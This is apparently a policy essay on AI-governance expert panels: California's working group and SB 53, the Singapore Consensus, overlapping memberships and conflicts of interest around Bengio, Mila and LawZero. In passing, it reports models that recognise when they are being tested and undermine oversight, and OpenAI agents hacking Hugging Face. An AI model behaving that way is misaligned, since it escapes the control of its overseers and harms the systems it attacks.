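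1. Companies should publish how they obtain data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. The public should also learn how people use the models.
2. Outsiders should assess the risks, and the law should protect researchers who test models in the public interest from bans and lawsuits.
3. Whistleblower protection could extend to contractors, and to dangers that break no law.
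4. Developers should have to report harmful incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable harms should start narrow and grow.
5. Rules should not rely on training compute alone to decide which companies they cover, and officials should be able to update the test. General measures of company size, such as headcount, are a poor guide, since small firms like China's DeepSeek can build very capable models.

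Some of this advice drew on what members of the group had written elsewhere. The case for incident reporting builds on a 2023 recommendation by a federal advisory committee, and the California group acknowledges in a footnote that some of its members also wrote that recommendation.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They also left out jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse, because they understood Newsom's request to be about frontier models.

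### What changed between March and June

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took comments until 8 April and received more than 60. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The group had promised not to publish the responses, but some respondents released their own. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers liability and insurance, among other topics. The Transparency Coalition, which favours regulation, had already welcomed the draft in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*.

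The most important additions to the final version, published on 17 June, concern catastrophic risks. Bommasani and colleagues write that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since March. In April, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report also cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and new evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

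Comparing the March draft with the final report is unusually clean because the authors, the convenor and the question stayed the same, and only the comments and three months of new evidence came in between. Several commenters had said that the draft was behind on current risks, so they probably deserve some credit for the changes. But much of the new material did not exist in March, so no choice of members could have put it in the draft.

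The remedies changed much less. The working group gave more attention to whistleblowers who are not employees and to models that companies use only internally, and it strengthened its criticism of compute thresholds. It did not propose any power for the state to stop a dangerous model. If the danger had grown as much as the group wrote, one might have expected it at least to discuss such a power.

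The final version also has more on conflicts between state and federal law, including how weaker federal rules overrode states' efforts on tobacco. This addition suited Newsom, since Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. His office released the report under a headline attacking Trump, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025). But federal conflict was also an obvious subject for anyone advising a state that month, so the addition is weak evidence that the governor influenced the text.

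### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025, saying that he was "closely monitoring" the group, according to Tech Policy Press. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to follow the final report more closely. By September, lawmakers had cut it back. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the committee lists the cuts and attributes them to opponents' concerns.

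| The group's advice | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Yes | Yes, for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Publish tests done before release | Results, and the limits placed on outside testers | Summaries, and how far outsiders took part |
| Disclose data sources and how people use models | No | No |
| Independent checks | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; companies describe any outside assessment |
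| Legal protection for outside researchers | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection, perhaps for contractors too | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from the public | Yes | Yes, with narrower definitions |
| Flexible thresholds that do not rely on compute alone | Compute and $100 million in revenue; the attorney general could update the definition | Compute, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties; a state department can only suggest updates |

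Of the group's recommendations, incident reporting carried over into law most fully. Developers must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The whistleblower rules follow the group in one important respect, by letting employees report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law.

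SB 53 uses a compute threshold as a first filter, an approach Bommasani and colleagues accepted, but it then assigns the heavier duties by revenue. A small company with a very dangerous model would face only the lighter duties, though the law firm ZwillGen notes that the law recognises possible risks from smaller systems and leaves them to future legislation.

The largest gap in SB 53 is the lack of audits. The group's motto was "trust but verify", but the law relies mostly on trust rather than independent checks. It bars companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator would have to find out that a statement was false. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which independent organisations can assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the bill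 as enacting one of the panel's main recommendations, but companies can choose whether to take part.

Lawmakers also focused on a narrower set of risks than the working group had. The group had adopted the three broad categories of the International AI Safety Report and repeated its judgement that the evidence was clearest for harms such as scams, bias and privacy violations. SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes without human oversight, or a model that evades control. Developers must also report some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures or kills anyone. The panel's advice therefore does not explain the law's focus on catastrophe. Wiener's earlier bill already had that focus, and California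 was dealing with deepfakes and robocall scams in separate laws.

### Did Newsom choose the answer?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. Several facts fit the suspicion that he had chosen the group to justify a lighter law. He had picked an opponent of SB 1047 to help lead it, and SB 53 is much lighter than that bill. SB 1047's penalty for a first offence could have exceeded $10 million for any model it covered, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Wiener himself, quoted by the California Governor's Office (2025), thanked Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation".

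The group wrote that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, called for mandatory disclosure and incident reporting, and warned that the chance to act might not last. Its report therefore gave the governor little support for doing nothing. In July, lawmakers drew on the report to add an audit requirement to the bill. They dropped it while negotiating with opponents, so the final law is weaker than the group's advice.

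Newsom's stated reasons for the veto also don't explain why he changed his mind. He had objected to singling out the largest models, and the group partly agreed with him, but SB 53 singles them out too. SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation. Events in Washington probably also helped. His veto message had cited the federal AI Safety Institute's ongoing work on national security risks, but by the time he signed SB 53, the Trump administration had renamed the institute and turned against regulation.

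The group probably had its largest effect on which options people discussed. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether California should require a shutdown capability or forbid the release of a model with unreasonable risks, the most contested parts of SB 1047. An honest broker, in Pielke's sense, would have set out those options next to disclosure and explained the drawbacks of each. The omission may reflect Li's known views, the authors' long-standing interest in transparency, or a wish not to reopen the debate over a bill the governor had just vetoed. Lawmakers who wanted to follow the experts in 2025 had a detailed case for disclosure and no assessment of stronger measures.

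## The same experts under different institutions

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of California's report, also helped to draft the EU's code of practice and wrote for the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has worked for more convenors. Britain made him chair of the International AI Safety Report, and the European Commission put him in charge of one of the code's four working groups. He also co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's scientific panel and helps to steer the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. The texts should be much alike if his opinions determined the advice, but should differ in line with the convenors' instructions if the convenors determined it.

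### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and its second on 18 and 19 May 2026. After each meeting the organisers published a "consensus" on research priorities. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, supplied four of the seven secretariat staff for the second edition. The others came from Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training.

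The steering committee has 14 members. Three work in Singapore and five at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute have all warned about losing control of AI. Chris Meserole comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of priorities. The team sent a draft to the steering committee and everyone attending the conference, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep the points on which most people agreed. Its account of this process mentions no vote and no procedure for recording dissent,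 so "consensus" here means what the writers judged to be widely shared.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Officials from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from the US government is listed.

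Critics can fairly object to the Forum's seat on the committee, since it gives the largest developers a say in which safety research governments should fund. But company employees were commenting on the same draft anyway, and the final text includes points a lobbyist would probably have removed. Casper and Mindermann write that better methods will not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers, and they want independent testers to have secure access to models. The companies gained more from the scope than from the seat, because the text covers technical research and excludes research on AI policy.

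The 2025 edition sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are running. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was failing. It covers work such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The writers also gave new weight to

- misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent
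- open models, which they put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones
- systems that undermine oversight, for example by recognising when someone is testing them, and the growing use of AI to supervise other AI

A companion report came out in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (letting people stop an agent partway through a task). The report describes some principles as already fairly easy to apply, but safety among many interacting agents as still a research problem.

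### Four texts with Bengio's name on them

| | EU code of practice (July 2025) | International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Singapore Consensus (July 2026) | UN panel (July and September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's role | Chair of one of four working groups | Chair, with the final say | One of 14 on the steering committee | Co-chair of 40 members |
| Leading risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Eight "emerging" risks, including those four | Cyberattacks, weapons, sexual images, mental health, agents, open models, loss of control | Present harms, then catastrophes and concentration of power; a later brief on loss of control |
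| Remedies | Commitments for companies | A survey of safeguards, company frameworks and resilience | Research, much of it shared between rivals | A mix of binding law and softer measures, and help for poorer countries |
| Policy recommendations | The code is itself a set of commitments | None | On research only | Relevant to policy without prescribing it |

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in all four. A panel on advanced AI would probably have listed them whoever was in the chair. Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force named almost the same three subjects in October 2026 without Bengio, though his influence is still a possible reason they appear in all four. There is less agreement on large-scale manipulation. The EU code makes it compulsory, but it isn't one of the Singapore Consensus's seven policy areas, and the American task force left it out too.

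The remedies vary much more, and they follow the convenors' instructions closely. The Commission needed something companies could sign, so the drafters wrote commitments. Singapore wanted American and Chinese institutions in the same room, so Casper and Mindermann look for "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors can share without losing much. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety. They also argue repeatedly that doubts about safety hold back adoption, a natural emphasis for a government that wants businesses to use AI.

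Only the UN panel emphasizes dependence. It warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose control over the technology's standards and safeguards, and that building advanced AI may take coalitions of countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a UN-backed Global AI Fund would be an inadequate response, since data centres built by a country's own firms may still run on Nvidia chips and American models.

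In September, Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, which none of the four bodies could have proposed. Britain, Singapore and the UN had ruled out policy recommendations in one form or another, and the code's drafters had to work within a law that does not provide for licensing. This is the clearest sign that a mandate can restrain even a prominent chair with firm views.

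The reports' tone doesn't match his level of authority either. He had the final say over the International AI Safety Report, yet it is more guarded about loss of control than the report of the UN panel, where he was one of 40 members. The two came out five months apart, so newer evidence may explain the difference.

Bengio is in some ways a poor test, because his views are close to what several of these convenors wanted to hear about. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind is a better one. She sat on the French commission, which answered "No" to the question of whether people should be afraid of AI. Two years later she sat on the UN panel, which warned that people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Neither body required every member to endorse every sentence, but she put her name to two texts that differ greatly in tone. Changes in convenor, question and date more easily explain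 the difference than a change of employer, since she worked for Google throughout.

### Nineteen people on more than one list

The published lists allow a rough count of how many people these bodies share. The count covers five of them:

- the chair, writers, senior advisers and advisers to the chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report (60 people)
- the EU's scientific panel (60)
- the UN panel (40)
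- the steering committee, writing coordinators and contributors of the 2026 Singapore Consensus (115)
- the French commission, without its rapporteurs (15)

Of the 269 people on the lists, 19 (about 7%) are on at least two. This count excludes secretariat staff, outside reviewers and the governments' nominees to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel.

| Lists | People |
|---|---|
| International report, EU, UN, Singapore | Yoshua Bengio |
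| International report, Singapore | Ben Bucknall, Stephen Casper, Stephen Clare, Sören Mindermann, Malcolm Murray, Kwan Yee Ng, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| International report, EU | Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz, Charlotte Stix |
| International report, UN | Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf |
| International report, France | Gaël Varoquaux |
| EU, Singapore | Adam Gleave |
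| UN, Singapore | Leslie Teo |
| UN, France | Joëlle Barral |

This count is a minimum. Including the International AI Safety Report's informal reviewers would raise it to 26 and add Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU panel. Extending it further back in time would add Jaan Tallinn, who sat on the Commission's 2018 group and contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

The overlap of seven per cent is smaller than critics who see a closed circle might expect. The EU panel shares only five of its 60 members with any other list, and the UN panel five of its 40. But the overlap is concentrated among the people who did the writing. Two of the Singapore Consensus's three lead writers, Casper and Mindermann, worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as did four of the 14 steering committee members. Sixteen of the 19 people on more than one list worked on that report.

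Institutions overlap as well as individuals. Bengio's institute, Mila, provides part of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, and two members of the Singapore steering committee are also from Mila. The institute says several members of its community contributed to the UN panel's first report.

### Why agreement between overlapping panels counts for less

Suppose a panel has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If a second panel of equal quality works independently and gives the same answer, the chance that both are right rises to about 84%, because two separate groups are unlikely to make the same mistake. If the second panel simply copies the first, the chance stays at 70%. If it copies half the time and works independently otherwise, the chance is about 75%.

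Nobody can measure how much real panels copy one another, and shared members are only one way it happens. Panels also read the same papers, and in AI many of those papers come from the same few companies. The glyphosate reviewers didn't have these influences in common, and they disagreed.

By this reasoning, agreement between the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report provides very little evidence that a shared claim is right. The Singapore Consensus takes some of its proposals from the report, uses the report's definition of general-purpose AI and models its structure on the 2025 edition. It acknowledges this openly and describes itself as a "complement" to the report. The problem arises when someone cites the two as separate confirmations of the same point.

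Agreement between the UN and EU panels is stronger evidence because Bengio is the only person on both. The panels chose loss of control as a subject within weeks of each other. However, they were reacting to the same incidents, so their agreement is better evidence that the incidents were serious than that the panels' explanations are correct.

If two panels share members, documents and a chair but reach different conclusions, something about their questions or rules must have caused the difference.

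### The Mila contract and the LawZero grant

*One Expert, Many Seats*, a November 2026 essay by Peter Kahl, is about the official side of this overlap. It describes two payments, one to Mila and one to LawZero, another non-profit that Bengio founded. Kahl stresses that his questions are for the institutions and that he is not accusing Bengio of anything.

On 23 April 2025 the British technology department published a procurement notice, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), for a £720,000 contract with Mila to deliver the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. DSIT held no competition, explaining that Bengio was a direct ministerial appointment, that the writers had to be accountable to him, and that employing them through "Yoshua's organisation" would create that link. It also cited Mila's technical expertise. On the form, it answered "Yes" to whether it had prepared a conflicts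 assessment. DSIT confirmed the award on 19 May, for work from June 2025 to March 2026. A UK government notice from August 2024 records an earlier £200,000 contract with Mila for the first report, also without competition.

By picking the chair, ministers had in effect picked the supplier. There is a good argument for this, since the obvious alternative, having the department employ the writers, would have made them answer to British officials and weakened the report's claim to independence. But the arrangement also extends the chair's power over the writers, already large under the report's rules, to their pay. A tender would have changed little, because any other supplier would have had to hire the people Bengio chose.

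According to Kahl, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the conflicts assessment or a summary. The minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment took place, which the department had given. The minister was right about the law, but the reply gave little information about what the assessment covered.

The second payment comes from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. When it launched in July 2025, the UK government named Bengio to its expert advisory board. The government's *The Alignment Project* put the fund at £15 million, and the fund later grew to more than £27 million. UK AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board. One of the 60 is Scientist AI, a LawZero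 project led by Bengio to build an AI system that is safe by design.

In October 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what part the board plays in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, whether any had recused themselves, and how much LawZero received. According to Kahl, the government replied that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions" and that LawZero was to get up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads. The grant goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. The government did not say what interests had been declared or whether anyone had recused themselves.

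The separation between the board and the grants rules out the suspicion that Bengio voted money to his own non-profit. Kahl's remaining point is that a board can favour an applicant without seeing an application if it helps decide what the fund is for, and the government did describe the board as guiding the direction of the research. However, the government published the first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so the board could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted it beforehand, and nobody has said whether they did.

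UK AISI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the project's backers. Bengio chairs the group that advises the Canadian institute and co-chairs a UN panel that assesses the companies' models. This resembles the tie to AI funders that Ahmed alleged at the UN, but the evidence of influence is just as thin, and the panel's critical brief on OpenAI's agents came after LawZero had won its grant.

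The British government has disclosed more about another conflict of interest. Matt Clifford took his job at Anthropic while chairing the research agency ARIA, and on 6 September he announced that he would step down as chair. McDonald (2026), the science minister, then sent the Commons science committee the terms for Clifford's last two months. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight. A seat on an advisory board with no power over grants is a much smaller conflict than a job at Anthropic, but a few similar sentences about the Alignment Project would have answered the Lords question.

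Kahl argues more broadly that each check covers a single decision. A procurement official assesses a contract, a grant panel assesses applications, and someone else vets an appointment, so all three can follow their rules without anyone considering how the roles affect one another. His modest remedy is for each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is giving them, without assuming that another body has done so. He cites the UN panel as a good example because officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed recusals where necessary. That praise is generous, since the UN does not publish the declarations.

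### One eminent expert or several outlooks

The case for returning to the same few people is partly practical. They already know the literature and each other's arguments, which helps to explain how the UN panel could produce a first report in about three months. A scientist of Bengio's standing can also get ministers to read a report and rivals to attend a meeting. His opinions are well known, so readers can allow for them, which is harder with an obscure panellist.

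A shortage of experts is a weaker reason for appointing the same people than it was in 2023. The UN panel had over 60 applicants for each seat. Many of them had probably never worked on frontier models, but a convenor with that many candidates does not have to keep choosing people who already sit on other panels.

The main risk is that one text repeats another's omissions. Roel Dobbe faulted the 2025 International AI Safety Report for neglecting the organisations that use AI. The Singapore Consensus is modelled on that edition and leaves out policy research. It does cover safety across whole organisations, so it repeats the omission only in part, but anyone who shares Dobbe's view would find both texts unbalanced in the same way.

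Recognition can also attract more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Kahl notes that when Britain appointed Bengio, it listed his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl admits that this explanation is speculative, because several independent judgements that Bengio is the best candidate would look the same from outside.

Sceptics of catastrophic risk receive fewer repeat invitations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, appear on only one of the five lists. Geoffrey Hinton, who is as worried as Bengio, also appears on only one, so the pattern does not prove that convenors avoid sceptics. But a convenor who wants a second opinion on the International AI Safety Report should first ask people who did not write it, whereas Singapore's organisers chose two of its contributors as lead writers.
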